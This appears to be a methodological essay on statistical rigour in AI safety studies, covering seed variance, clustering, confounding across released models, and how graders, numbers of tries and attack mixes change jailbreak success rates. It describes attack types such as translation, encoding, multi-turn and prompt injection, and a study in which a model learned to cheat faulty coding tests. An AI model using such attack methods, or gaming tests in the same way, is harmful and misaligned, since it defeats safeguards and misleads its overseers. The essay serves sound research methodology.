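The number of models a study needs also rises steeply as the effect shrinks. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study that is not about safety, found that accuracy varied by 7.7 points across three seeds. It estimates that its largest effect, 6.3 points, would need about 11 seeds per arm, while an effect of 3.2 points would need about 40.

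Showing that two methods are equally safe also takes many runs. Knopov and Shvai revisited a comparison of two ways to train an image model, in which each method had two runs and the average scores were within 0.006 of each other. Even if the methods were identical, the experiment would have needed about 12 runs per method for an 80% chance of showing that they differ by less than 0.01. With two runs per method, the chance was about 3%.

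Ten runs per arm is realistic for fine-tuning but usually impractical for pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), pretraining one fairly small model used 32 processors for six to seven days, while fine-tuning used about four processors for four hours. One pretraining run therefore used as much processor time as roughly 300 fine-tuning runs.

### Fixing the seed

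An approach that takes less compute is to train both arms with the same seed, so that chance affects them in the same way. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models once on each of 13 datasets that can cause emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that follows training on narrow bad examples. For 12 of the datasets, they also used the same seed to train a control on the same questions with harmless answers. They argue that a difference between a model and its control therefore can't come from training randomness.

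Pretraining runs that share a seed are probably almost as independent as runs with different seeds. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their models twice more from its original seed, gave all three versions the same safety training, and compared which prompts broke each model. Models from the same seed correlated at 0.844, barely more than models from different seeds (0.814), while models that shared a single pretraining run correlated at 0.985. Tiny differences in how processors carry out arithmetic were enough to make the same-seed runs diverge.

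Fine-tuning is much shorter than pretraining, so runs may diverge less. But the two arms train on different answers, so they diverge from the start. A shared seed gives them the same data order and starting values, but these may not affect both arms equally.

### The smallest p-value a few runs can give

A permutation test shows how having few runs limits the strength of a study's evidence. The test calculates how often a random division of the scores into two groups would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Ten runs can be divided into two arms of five in 252 ways. Even if every run in one arm scores higher than every run in the other, two divisions are that extreme, the real one and the same split with the arms swapped. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/252, or about 0.008.

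| Runs per arm | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

Three seeds is a common choice. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), for example, repeats its experiments three times by default and reports the average. With three runs per arm, a permutation test cannot reach p < 0.05 however large the effect. A t-test can, but only by assuming that the scores are normally distributed, and three values are too few to check that.

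In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) show how to use the training run as the unit of analysis. They used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model on coding problems with faulty tests, which it learned to pass by cheating. Models that learn to cheat this way can become misaligned more broadly. They tested whether they could prevent this broader misalignment by first training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that present such cheating as acceptable.

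The documents increased misalignment. The main chart shows this with error bars calculated from the pooled evaluation samples of all runs, and the paper warns that such bars can understate the variation between runs. An appendix therefore reduces each run to a single score. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, and the five runs without them between 0.25 and 0.36. Nine runs can be split into groups of four and five in 126 ways. Because the groups differ in size, swapping them can't produce a second, equally extreme split, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, again about 0.008, which the result reached. Without one of the evaluations, p was 0.016, so the conclusion doesn't depend on that evaluation.

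The four runs apparently all start from one model trained on the documents. If so, only the reinforcement learning was repeated, and the p-value accounts for random variation in that stage but not in the training on documents.

Some evidence suggests that this second kind of luck is small. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used the same document technique, usually with one fine-tuned model per setting, but repeated one setting five times with resampled documents and got very similar results. However, it measured a different behaviour and did not follow the document training with the reinforcement learning that Jose and Stastny used. Jose and Stastny note that they tested only one base model and one training environment.

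### What extra answers are worth

Thousands of answers from a few models are worth something, and a formula from survey statistics shows how much. If N answers come from models that each gave m answers, then

effective sample size = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r).

The denominator is called the design effect. The intra-cluster correlation r is the share of total variance that lies between models. In Fraser's noisiest case, r is roughly 0.033² ÷ (0.775 × 0.225), or 0.0062. Five runs with 440 answers each give 2,200 answers, and the design effect is 1 + 439 × 0.0062, or about 3.7. The 2,200 answers are equivalent to about 590 independent ones. Even with unlimited answers per run, five runs would be equivalent to at most 5 ÷ 0.0062, or about 800, independent answers.

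Even a tiny correlation matters because m is so large. In a worked example in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, an r of only 0.01 more than triples the standard errors when each cluster has 1,000 observations.

The formula also applies to models that share a parent. In Chang and colleagues' study, the pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often models broke, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. These percentages have wide margins of error. Among models with the same data, the pretraining run accounts for 32/51 of the variance, so r is about 0.63. Six copies of one pretrained model, each with its own safety-training seed, count as 6 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.63), or about 1.4 independent models. A team that studies pretraining data therefore gains very little by repeating only the safety training, even though that stage takes less compute.

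The full penalty applies only to some questions. *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?* (Bottomley, Kirby and colleagues, 2016) gives a more general formula for regression, in which the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r<sub>x</sub>r<sub>y</sub>, where r<sub>y</sub> is the correlation of the outcome within a cluster and r<sub>x</sub> is that of the supposed cause. A property of the training data is the same for every answer a model gives, so r<sub>x</sub> is 1 and the simple formula holds. If a team compares two attacks and tries both equally on every model, r<sub>x</sub> is close to zero and the penalty disappears.

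A study needs several models if attacks work differently on different ones. Chang and colleagues found that when one attack template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed 25.3% of the time on a model from another pretraining run with the same data.

Software can correct standard errors for clustering, but Bottomley and colleagues found that the usual corrections work badly when there are few clusters and both the cause and the outcome vary strongly between clusters. With five models per dataset, it is safer to give each model one score and compare the scores, as Jose and Stastny did.

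### When one or two runs are enough

Many researchers would object that the effects in this field are often too large for the number of independent models to matter, and they are partly right. Hurlbert later pointed out that valid tests exist for some experiments without replicated treatments.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 Alpaca examples, and its attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The original model is fixed, so only the fine-tuned one varies with the seed. Chance would rarely move its rate by more than two standard deviations, which is 8 points with the worst-case spread from Fraser's study and 35 points with the widest spread in the table. The rise of 69 points is well beyond both, so one run is enough to conclude that this recipe damages this model, although it gives only a rough idea of how much.

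A single run can't show the spread between runs, so the argument needs an estimate from elsewhere. Repeating one typical setting five times, as *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* did, takes little compute. The team has to measure the spread for the outcome it cares about, because the spread can differ between outcomes. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, changing the seed moved accuracy by 7.7 points but left the share of reasoning in Greek at 100% every time.

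One run is also enough to show that something can happen, such as a model losing its refusals after training on harmless data. Estimating how often it happens takes more runs.

With a budget for only a few runs, it may be better to vary the base model than only the seed. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider the trade-off between single runs on five models and five runs on one. Repeated runs are better for a claim about one particular model, but single runs on several unrelated models are better for a claim about a dataset's effect on models generally, because they vary both the base model and the seed. If a dataset made all eight models tested this way less safe, the probability of all eight changing in the same direction by chance would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008.

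None of this helps when two filtered datasets differ by three or four points, or when ranking datasets with similar results. With one run per dataset, such comparisons are little better than guesses.

Anyone who downloads a model also gets the result of a single training run, and seldom learns how its developers chose that run. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) examined the public descriptions of 296 popular fine-tuned models and found that none reported how often the training recipe fails. Two described the released model as the best of three seeds. On average, the best of three runs scores about 0.85 standard deviations above its recipe's mean on the measure the developers used to choose it.

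## Comparing released models

Studies of released models take the least computing of the three designs but are the most exposed to confounding. Researchers who correlate the attack success rate (ASR) with model size or training method control none of the training decisions, and developers change many of them at once.

### What comes with the developer

Wang and colleagues tested 59 small models. The oldest, Dolly, was released in April 2023, was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens of text, and fulfilled 76% of plain harmful requests. The Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, were trained on 36 trillion tokens and fulfilled between 23% and 36%. Developers also changed architectures and safety training in those two years, so release date is a confounder, and the comparison can't separate the effect of more text from the effects of those changes.

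The developer is a confounder too. A company with a large budget can train on more text, build more capable models and pay for more safety training. Of these, the amount of safety training probably affects ASR most directly, but developers rarely publish it. Wang and colleagues listed the training datasets as unknown for 28 of the 59 models.

A model's general ability is partly a result of its size and training text, so it mediates their effects, but it also tends to indicate a well-funded developer. Adjusting for ability may therefore remove some confounding along with part of the effect under study.

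Models can differ greatly in safety even when the usual factors match. Wang and colleagues tested seven versions of TinyLlama, all with 1.1 billion parameters, 3 trillion training tokens and nearly the same score on a test of general knowledge. The versions' average attack success rates ranged from 26% to 59%. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether much larger models use harmful tools when acting as agents. It reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both ranked high in ability, but Gemini had one of the highest propensities for harm and Claude one of the lower ones.

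Confounding by developer can reverse a conclusion about size. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, the attack success rate was 30.8% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters (3B), 18.4% for an 8B Llama and 62.0% for a 7B Mistral. Comparing the two Llamas suggests that larger models are safer, but comparing the 3B Llama with the Mistral, which comes from a different developer, suggests the opposite.

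### Fifty-nine small models

Wang and colleagues tested models with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters, from 15 families of one to 12 models each. They asked every model 70 harmful questions, five in each of 14 categories. One of the 12 "attack methods" is asking the question plainly, so there are 11 attacks and a baseline. A trained classifier graded the answers.

The team then correlated the ASR of each method, and the average, with five factors: size, number of training tokens, and scores on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), instruction-following and reasoning. Some of the rank correlations were:

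| Method | Size | Training tokens | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | −0.21 | −0.49 | −0.71 |
| Hand-written templates | +0.09 | −0.52 | −0.33 |
| Repeated rewording by another model | +0.28 | −0.13 | −0.07 |
| Strings found by an algorithm (one of five methods) | −0.17 | −0.52 | −0.60 |
| Templates evolved by an algorithm | +0.44 | −0.02 | +0.36 |
| Template plus a string found by an algorithm | +0.50 | +0.15 | +0.55 |
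| Conversation over several turns | +0.41 | +0.14 | +0.54 |
| Average of all 12 | +0.11 | −0.24 | −0.33 |

With this many models, a correlation had to exceed about 0.33 in magnitude to remain significant after a correction for 65 tests.

Size barely correlates with average ASR, but the average combines two opposite trends. Plain harmful requests succeeded less often against more capable models, while the multi-turn attack succeeded more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that capable models are better at both recognising harmful requests and following complicated attacks.

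There is good evidence that weak models fail to follow complicated attacks. The two MobiLlama models fulfilled 53% and 64% of plain requests, so they were clearly not refusing on principle, yet they fulfilled only 1% and 9% under the multi-turn attack. When another model scored the answers for relevance, the families that seemed to resist complex attacks scored lowest.

The claim about plain requests is less secure, because capable models may come from developers who do more safety training. If ability were responsible, the correlation should also appear within families. In the study's published tables, it appears in some families but not others. The rank correlation between MMLU and the success of plain requests is −0.89 among the six H2O-Danube models, but close to zero among the 11 Qwen models with a listed score. All the TinyLlama models score about 25 on MMLU, roughly what guessing achieves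 on a four-option test, and all the Phi models score about 70. The overall correlation of −0.71 is therefore due in large part to differences between families.

Wang and colleagues took MMLU scores from developers' papers and model cards, so the scores may not be comparable. The score listed for SmolLM2-1.7B is 19.3, which is worse than guessing and worse than the score of a model from the same family less than a tenth its size, so it may come from another version of the test. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Safety, or Just Capability?* by testing all their models on the same 500 MMLU questions.

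### Counting families

Models from one family resemble each other, so 59 models contain less information than 59 unrelated ones. The design effect from the previous section gives a rough correction. The average family has 59 ÷ 15, or 3.9, models. If the correlation of ASR within families is 0.7, the effective sample size is

59 ÷ (1 + 2.9 × 0.7) ≈ 19.

With 19 independent cases, a correlation must reach about 0.46 in magnitude to be significant at the 0.05 level, before any correction for multiple tests. The −0.71 correlation between MMLU and plain requests easily passes this threshold, as does the +0.54 for the multi-turn attack, by a smaller margin. The +0.44 correlation between size and the evolved templates falls just short, with p at about 0.06.

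The within-family correlation of 0.7 is an assumption. It is reasonable for plain requests, where the study's results imply a value of about 0.75, but for average ASR they imply about 0.5. The calculation also treats all families as equally large. Because a few large families supply many of the models, the effective sample size falls to about 13 if every model counts equally. The correlation of −0.71 remains statistically significant at that size, but the correlation of +0.54 becomes borderline.

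For size, however, the full penalty is too large, because most families include several sizes. In this study, the within-family correlation of log size is only about 0.25. The design effect is therefore 1 + 2.9 × 0.25 × 0.7, or about 1.5, so the 59 models count as about 39, and the +0.44 is significant again. MMLU scores differ more between families than sizes do, so the penalty for MMLU is closer to the full one.

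Resampling whole developers instead of single models avoids assuming how strongly models from the same developer are correlated. Wang, Han and colleagues did this for 19 models and two tests of harmful compliance, one of which used jailbreaks. After adjustment for general knowledge, the two safety scores correlated at +0.72, but the 95% interval was wide, from +0.17 to +0.97.

The same study shows that correlations based on only a few models can be unreliable. With seven models, scores on two safety tests had a rank correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02, and leaving out one developer's models gave values from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on the developer. A quarter of random seven-model subsets of the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, either positive or negative.

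These corrections deal only with chance, not with confounding by developer.

### Does size matter within a family?

Comparing sizes within a family removes much of the developer's influence. In Wang and colleagues' study, 13 series (a series is one release within a family, such as Qwen2.5) include more than one size. In at least ten of them, the largest model has a higher average ASR than the smallest. The gap is 23 points for SmolLM but only one point for Qwen2. This suggests that ASR tends to rise with size within a series. The tendency is barely visible in the overall correlation of +0.11, partly because the Phi models are among both the largest and the safest in the study.

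Other studies differ even on whether larger models are easier or harder to attack. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, found that template attacks succeeded far less often on larger models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama families. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, found that larger DeepSeek models were generally easier to attack. *HarmBench* (2024), a standardised test of attacks and defences, found no correlation between size and robustness within six model families.

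| Study | Family | Sizes | Attack | ASR, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pal | Qwen2.5 | 0.5B to 72B | templates | 70.8% to 12.6% |
| Pal | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 1B to 70B | templates | 65.6% to 17.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.2 | 1B to 3B | average of 12 methods | 29.1% to 39.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | SmolLM | 135M to 1.7B | average of 12 methods | 35.0% to 58.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | DeepSeek, distilled | 1.5B to 32B | strings found by an algorithm | 33.4% to 55.3% |
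| *HarmBench* | six families | 7B to 70B | four methods | no correlation |

Some of this disagreement comes from confounders that remain when models in the same family are compared. Pal ran the small models locally in compressed form and reached the large ones through hosted services with different settings, and the Llama comparison mixes two generations. Pal points out that running one model both ways would have separated size from these conditions. Compression probably didn't make the small models more vulnerable, because Wang and colleagues found that compressing Qwen2.5 models slightly lowered their ASR, though with different compression methods. Grading error doesn't seem to explain the whole gap either, since after Pal subtracted every incoherent answer, the small models other than Phi still averaged about 40% and the large ones about 16%.

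The DeepSeek models are hardly a family. DeepSeek made them by distillation, which here means fine-tuning existing models on answers from its large R1 model. The 8B version started from a Llama model and the others from Qwen models, so the starting point varies along with the size. The trend also depends on the attack. Wu and colleagues found that plain requests succeeded 34.4% of the time on the smallest model and 40.0% on the largest, while one automated attack succeeded slightly less often on the largest. They still write that the growth in parameters "may exacerbate misalignment".

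The effect of model size may also depend on safety training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that larger Qwen2.5 chat models resisted harmful requests better. It attributes this to safety training, because larger models needed fewer examples to learn from training against attacks. On one classification task, which involved no such safety training, larger models were no more robust. If this explanation is right, the effect of size can only be measured for a given amount of safety training.

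Prompt injection, a related kind of attack, hides instructions in text that a model processes. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that attack success rates rose fairly steadily with model size in the Gemma-3 family but irregularly in Qwen-3. One attack worked 75% of the time on the 0.6B Qwen-3 model but only 3% of the time on the 1.7B model.

The most telling disagreement is between Pal's and Wang's studies, which ranked the same two released models in opposite orders. Under Pal's templates, Llama-3.2-1B had an ASR of 65.6% and the 3B version 53.8%. Under Wang's hand-written templates, the 1B version had an ASR of 7.4% and the 3B version 16.9%. Training can't explain the reversal because the models were the same, so it must come from the templates, the requests, the grader or the way each team ran the models.

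The unit used to measure a jailbreak's effect can also change the conclusion. Pal's large models are safer with and without a jailbreak, but measuring in percentage points makes them seem specially protected against jailbreaks. Pal's templates raised the ASR of the smallest Qwen2.5 model by 59 points, from 11.8% on plain requests, and that of the largest by 11 points, from 1.8%. The templates multiplied the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by 18 for the smallest model and by 8 for the largest. Across all 12 of Pal's models, this factor lay between 6 and 18, and the average difference in it between small and large models almost vanished after a plausible correction for grading errors.

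### An extra stage of preference training

Wang and colleagues also compared pairs of models that differ in one stage of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate example answers. Some developers then add direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers, with one in each pair marked as better. The study reports that, in most cases, models with only SFT were 10% to 40% more robust than versions with DPO added. Its main results table contains three such pairs of models.

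| Model | Plain requests, SFT only | Plain requests, with DPO | Average ASR, SFT only | Average ASR, with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-2B | 18.6% | 45.7% | 41.7% | 60.5% |
| H2O-Danube-1.8B | 61.4% | 60.0% | 53.3% | 62.7% |
| H2O-Danube2-1.8B | 41.4% | 51.4% | 55.7% | 62.7% |

The DPO version had a higher average ASR in all three pairs. Across the 36 individual comparisons (12 methods for each pair), its ASR was at least ten points higher in about half. Half of those cases come from MiniCPM.

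Comparing two versions of the same model is much better than comparing unrelated models. The two versions share a developer, size, architecture and pretraining text, so none of these can explain a difference between them. They presumably also share a pretraining run, which removes an important source of random variation.

But pairing does not examine the content of the preference data. Wang and colleagues suggest that data which rewards helpfulness, with too few examples of refusal, weakens what the model learned during SFT. If so, the problem is the data rather than DPO itself. Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-1B support this reading, since they also went through DPO and are among the safest models in the study, with average attack success rates of 27.5% and 29.1%.

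Any extra training might also have weakened the refusals. Testing that would require training the SFT model for the same number of further steps without preference pairs. Luck in the DPO runs is a less likely explanation, at least for MiniCPM, whose average rose by 19 points. Still, the three model pairs would all move in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time, and they come from only two developers.

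Wang and colleagues' comparison of distilled models also suggests that the content of the training data matters more than the name of the method. A 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had an average attack success rate of 28.9%. Two models of the same size, distilled from the same family of teachers but with examples of reasoning about safety, had rates of 6.7% and 1.6%.

### Findings and caveats

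Wang and colleagues describe their analysis of factors as "largely observational" and write that "most released checkpoints do not allow strict causal attribution". They warn that even models in the same family often differ in undisclosed ways.

Their headline claims are stronger. The abstract says only that vulnerability is "closely related to training details", but the list of contributions says that training data and techniques "largely account for" the differences in security. One numbered finding is that reasoning and long-context abilities "amplify vulnerability" to sophisticated attacks. The finding about DPO is more careful, saying that DPO "may inadvertently compromise safety", but it gives the figure of 10% to 40% right beside that phrase.

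A developer who read only the findings might drop DPO and expect the attack success rate to fall by the reported amount. The paper's advice to check a model's safety after every stage of training is safer to follow, because it makes sense whether or not DPO caused the higher rate.

### Better comparisons

Researchers comparing many released models can give each model family its own baseline in a regression. The estimate then depends only on how models differ from others in their family, so anything the whole family shares doesn't affect it. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) used this method to study how much playing different characters changes a model's moral judgements. Many developers don't publish model sizes, so the study ranked the models within each series from smallest to largest. Larger models' judgements seemed to change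 slightly more, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

Family baselines can't help with a factor that never varies within a family, such as a developer's policy on filtering data. The effective sample size there is the number of families. Wang and colleagues could average the attack success rate within each family and correlate the 15 averages with the factor, but the correlation would have to be about 0.5 to be statistically significant.

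Comparing two models works best when both come from the same pretraining run and differ in one later step, such as DPO or compression. Models of different sizes can never share a pretraining run, so random variation in pretraining always affects comparisons of size. This matters especially for claims about particular attacks. Chang and colleagues looked for the most effective of 91 attack templates on each of their models. Both models had the same most effective template in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. If a template works on a 3B model but not on a 1B model from the same family, the difference may come from the separate pretraining runs rather than from size.

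A negative-control outcome, which the supposed cause should not affect but likely confounders would, can expose hidden confounding. Wang and colleagues compared two versions of Phi-3-mini, one able to read about 4,000 tokens at once and the other 128,000. They report that the long-context version was more vulnerable to attacks with long prompts, and suggest that this is because it can process such prompts in full. Attacks with short prompts could serve as the negative control. The two versions should respond alike to them if that explanation is right, but the long-context version should do worse on them too if it simply has weaker safety training.

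The long-context version's attack success rate was 12 to 16 points higher on the three attacks that the team classed as long, but on the other nine the two versions differed by an average of only 0.3 points. A general weakness in safety training is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the control can't rule out a confounder that affects only long prompts. For example, Microsoft may have trained the long-context version to follow long instructions more faithfully, which could raise the success rate even for prompts that fit easily into the shorter window.

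## How the choice of attacks and test questions shapes the result

Pal's study and Wang and colleagues' study ranked two Llama models in opposite orders. This may have happened without either team making a mistake, because a different choice of attacks, requests or grader can change the attack success rate (ASR) enough to reverse a conclusion about a model's training.

### What an attack success rate estimates

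Chouldechova and colleagues treat the attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of a probability. A threat model with three parts defines this probability, the estimand. The success criteria determine which answers count as harmful. The goal distribution describes what attackers ask for and how often. The conditions cover what attackers know and can do, including how many tries they get. A real study has to approximate the success criteria with a grader and the goal distribution with a list of requests.

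They compare this with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients survive for three years under a new treatment and 40% under the old one. These numbers describe only the patients in the trial, so saying that the treatment helps patients in general requires an inference to a wider population. Calling it better also requires an argument that three-year survival is the right measure, since side effects and cost may matter too. Concluding from attack success rates that model A is safer than model B requires the same two steps.

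A comparison of attack success rates (ASRs) has to meet two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the quantities the ASRs are meant to estimate, their estimands, are worth comparing. A medical study would fail this requirement if it compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR accurately measures its own estimand. Accurate measurement doesn't help if the estimand is badly defined. For example, a study that defined a harmful answer as one containing the word "hibiscus" could detect every case without measuring anything about safety.

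Real success criteria can differ almost as much. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 requests for each. One attack translates the request into a language that is rare in training data. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under keyword matching, which counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. It succeeded in only 4 cases (2.7%) when a language model graded the answers with a rubric that also covers how specific and convincing they are. Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and last under the rubric. Keyword matching estimates how often a model fails to refuse rather than how often it helps. When the team read 50 of the translation attack's answers, 31 simply translated the request back into English.

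The list of requests can be just as misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that another team had based on companies' usage policies. Between 31% and 52% of them, depending on the model, had succeeded even without a jailbreak. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. One request in the adult content category was for tips on using dating apps. If training data makes a model more willing to answer ordinary questions about dating, its ASR on this list will rise even though the model is no less safe.

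### How many tries

If each of K independent tries succeeds with probability p, the probability that they all fail is (1 − p)^K, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 1%, the probability of at least one success is about 60% in 90 tries and 98% in 400, even though each try is still only 1% likely to succeed.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that overlooked the number of tries each attack got. The paper reported an ASR of 89% for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival attack, and concluded that its own was more effective. But its attack got 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one for grading, while the rival got a single answer. In another study, plain requests had succeeded 31% of the time on a smaller Llama 2 model with one try each. Chouldechova and colleagues asked the same plain requests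 50 times each, with highly random generation, and 83% succeeded at least once. Most of the jailbreaks in the earlier study had scored below 60% on this model, with about 50 tries each. The two teams used slightly different graders, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent effectiveness may have come from the extra tries.

Studies of training data usually allow the same number of tries per request for every model, but that number can still determine which model looks safer. Suppose model C always gives in to 15% of requests and never to the rest, while model D has an independent 5% chance of giving in on each try at any request. With one try per request, D looks safer, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 5% compared with 15% for C. C stays at 15% with more tries, but D rises to 19% with four tries and 64% with 20, so C then looks safer.

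Something similar happens in real models. Chouldechova and colleagues made Llama 2's answers more random and found that the average success rate per try stayed near 20%, except at the most extreme settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none. Fine-tuning that makes a model's answers more varied could have the same effect, and would then seem harmful in a study with 50 tries per request but not in a study with one.

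Nguyen and colleagues showed that changing the rules of a test can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On the model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time, and one that uses a fictional scenario succeeded 32% of the time. The rewriting attack could use up to 25 answers per request, and the fictional scenario only one. When the team allowed both up to five, the fictional scenario succeeded 66% of the time and rewriting 16%. However, the rewriting attack also went from five separate searches to one, so it's unclear how much of the reversal came from the number of answers allowed.

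The team ran no significance tests, but both gaps in the results are more than three standard errors wide, so the choice of these 50 requests probably doesn't explain them. The team didn't repeat the whole experiment, so nobody knows how much the results would vary from run to run. The paper also doesn't fully specify which candidate answers each grader received, which matters for attacks that produce several.

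The same team then sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2, 100 times each, at a common default level of randomness. With a single try, none had succeeded. With 100 tries, half succeeded under the rubric and all succeeded under keyword matching. When the researchers read the answers informally, they judged that about 42% of the requests had succeeded. Extra tries also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and each request gets 50 harmless answers, it will flag at least one answer for about 40% of requests.

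### The mix of attacks

Suppose two copies of a model, A and B, are fine-tuned on different data, and only B's data has some property X. A team tests both with single-turn attacks, which use one message, and multi-turn attacks, which spread the request over a conversation.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR under each single-turn attack | 10% | 40% |
| ASR under each multi-turn attack | 60% | 20% |
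| Average over ten single-turn attacks and one multi-turn | 14.5% | 38.2% |
| Average with equal weight for each type | 35% | 30% |

If the attack suite contains ten single-turn attacks and one multi-turn attack, A looks much safer and the team reports that X makes models unsafe. If the team gives the two types equal weight, B looks slightly safer and X seems to protect the model. Both calculations are correct, but they use different weights. With a weight of w on multi-turn attacks, A's average is 10 + 50w and B's is 40 − 20w, so B looks safer when w is above 3/7, or about 43%.

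The right weight for each attack depends on what attackers do, which a team rarely knows. An attacker who can use either type will choose the one that works better, which gives 60% for A and 40% for B. A plain average over a suite assumes that attackers use every attack equally often. Wang and colleagues' average gives their multi-turn attack a weight of one twelfth, even though the correlation between model size and attack success rate changes sign depending on the attack.

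How models rank can depend on where a test places the attack. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models against prompt injection, with the hostile text in either of two parts of the interface between a model and its tools. Ranking the models by the worse of their two results, rather than by their results for one location, changed the order of 15 of the 78 pairs of models (19.2%).

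Two attacks can give different results even when the requests and the grader stay the same. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested many settings of two attacks, one that rewords the request and one that disguises it in a code.

| | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording, best of 9 settings | 69% | 75% |
| Rewording, average setting | 39.7% | 51.6% |
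| Rewording, requests that succeeded under any setting | 88% | 93% |
| Encoding, best of 36 settings | 81% | 52% |
| Encoding, average setting | 15.9% | 7.1% |
| Encoding, requests that succeeded under any setting | 100% | 85% |

By all three summaries, the Qwen model looks less safe than the Mistral model under rewording but safer under encoding. The Qwen model is less than a tenth the size of the Mistral model, so it may simply fail to understand the encoded requests. If so, any training that improves a model's general ability could raise its ASR under encoding attacks without changing its willingness to help with harmful requests.

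Each summary also measures something different. The best setting shows the danger from an attacker who has tuned the attack, and the average shows the danger from one who picks a setting at random. Counting success under any setting gives the encoding attack 36 tries, so some of that increase may come from the number of tries rather than the variety of settings. On Mistral-7B, the encoding attack's ASR ranged from 0% to 81% across settings, so a study that tried only one could have found the attack either useless or highly effective.

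### The choice of questions

Studies of emergent misalignment often reduce a model's behaviour to one number, the share of misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions from the first study of the phenomenon. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE to find out what this number misses. It contains 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content. For each behaviour, it measures how far fine-tuning moved the model toward the worst possible rate:

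shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before).

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means that the model now always misbehaves.

The team measured all 104 combinations of its eight models and 13 datasets in both ways. The single number tracked the overall amount of change fairly well (its rank correlation with the average shift was 0.84), but it was much worse at showing what had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with the same rate on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The largest difference within a pair was typically 0.28, about four times what the team got by resampling the test items for a single model. Deception was the most common source of large differences.

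The choice of test questions affects claims about which data is dangerous. Averaged over the eight models, a dataset of insecure code and a dataset of wrong mathematics both scored 0.00 on the eight questions. On the other set of questions, however, insecure code produced a shift of 0.18 in discrimination, and wrong mathematics a shift of 0.31 in deception. The two sets ranked 21% of pairs of datasets in opposite orders, so a team comparing two datasets could reach the opposite conclusion by using the other set.

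The evidence has three weaknesses. The 1,317 pairs come from only 104 training runs, so they are far from independent. Deception was already common before fine-tuning, with rates between 0.46 and 0.70, so a shift of 0.31 means a rise of only about 9 to 17 percentage points. The eight-question rate measures behavior after fine-tuning, while the shifts measure the change from before it, so the two could give different results even if the questions were equally good.

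The choice of harmful requests matters in a similar way. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 264 requests, with and without jailbreaks. On average, jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%, a gap of 7.6 points. The gap was 15.1 points for violent crimes but −2.6 for sexual content, so jailbreaks seemed to make the models slightly safer there. The average gap would have been 13.6 points if the suite had included only the requests about violent crime, non-violent crime and weapons, and 1.6 points if it had included only those about hate, privacy, self-harm and sexual content. These figures are rough, partly because there were only 24 requests per category. For example, the 1.56% unsafe rate for violent crimes without jailbreaks is three answers out of 192.

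### Attacks tuned on a different model

A fixed attack uses the same prepared prompts on every model, while an adaptive attack adjusts its prompts based on the target model's responses. Fixed attacks require fewer resources and are easier to repeat, but researchers have to develop them on some model, and the choice of that model can affect the results in ways that look like an effect of training.

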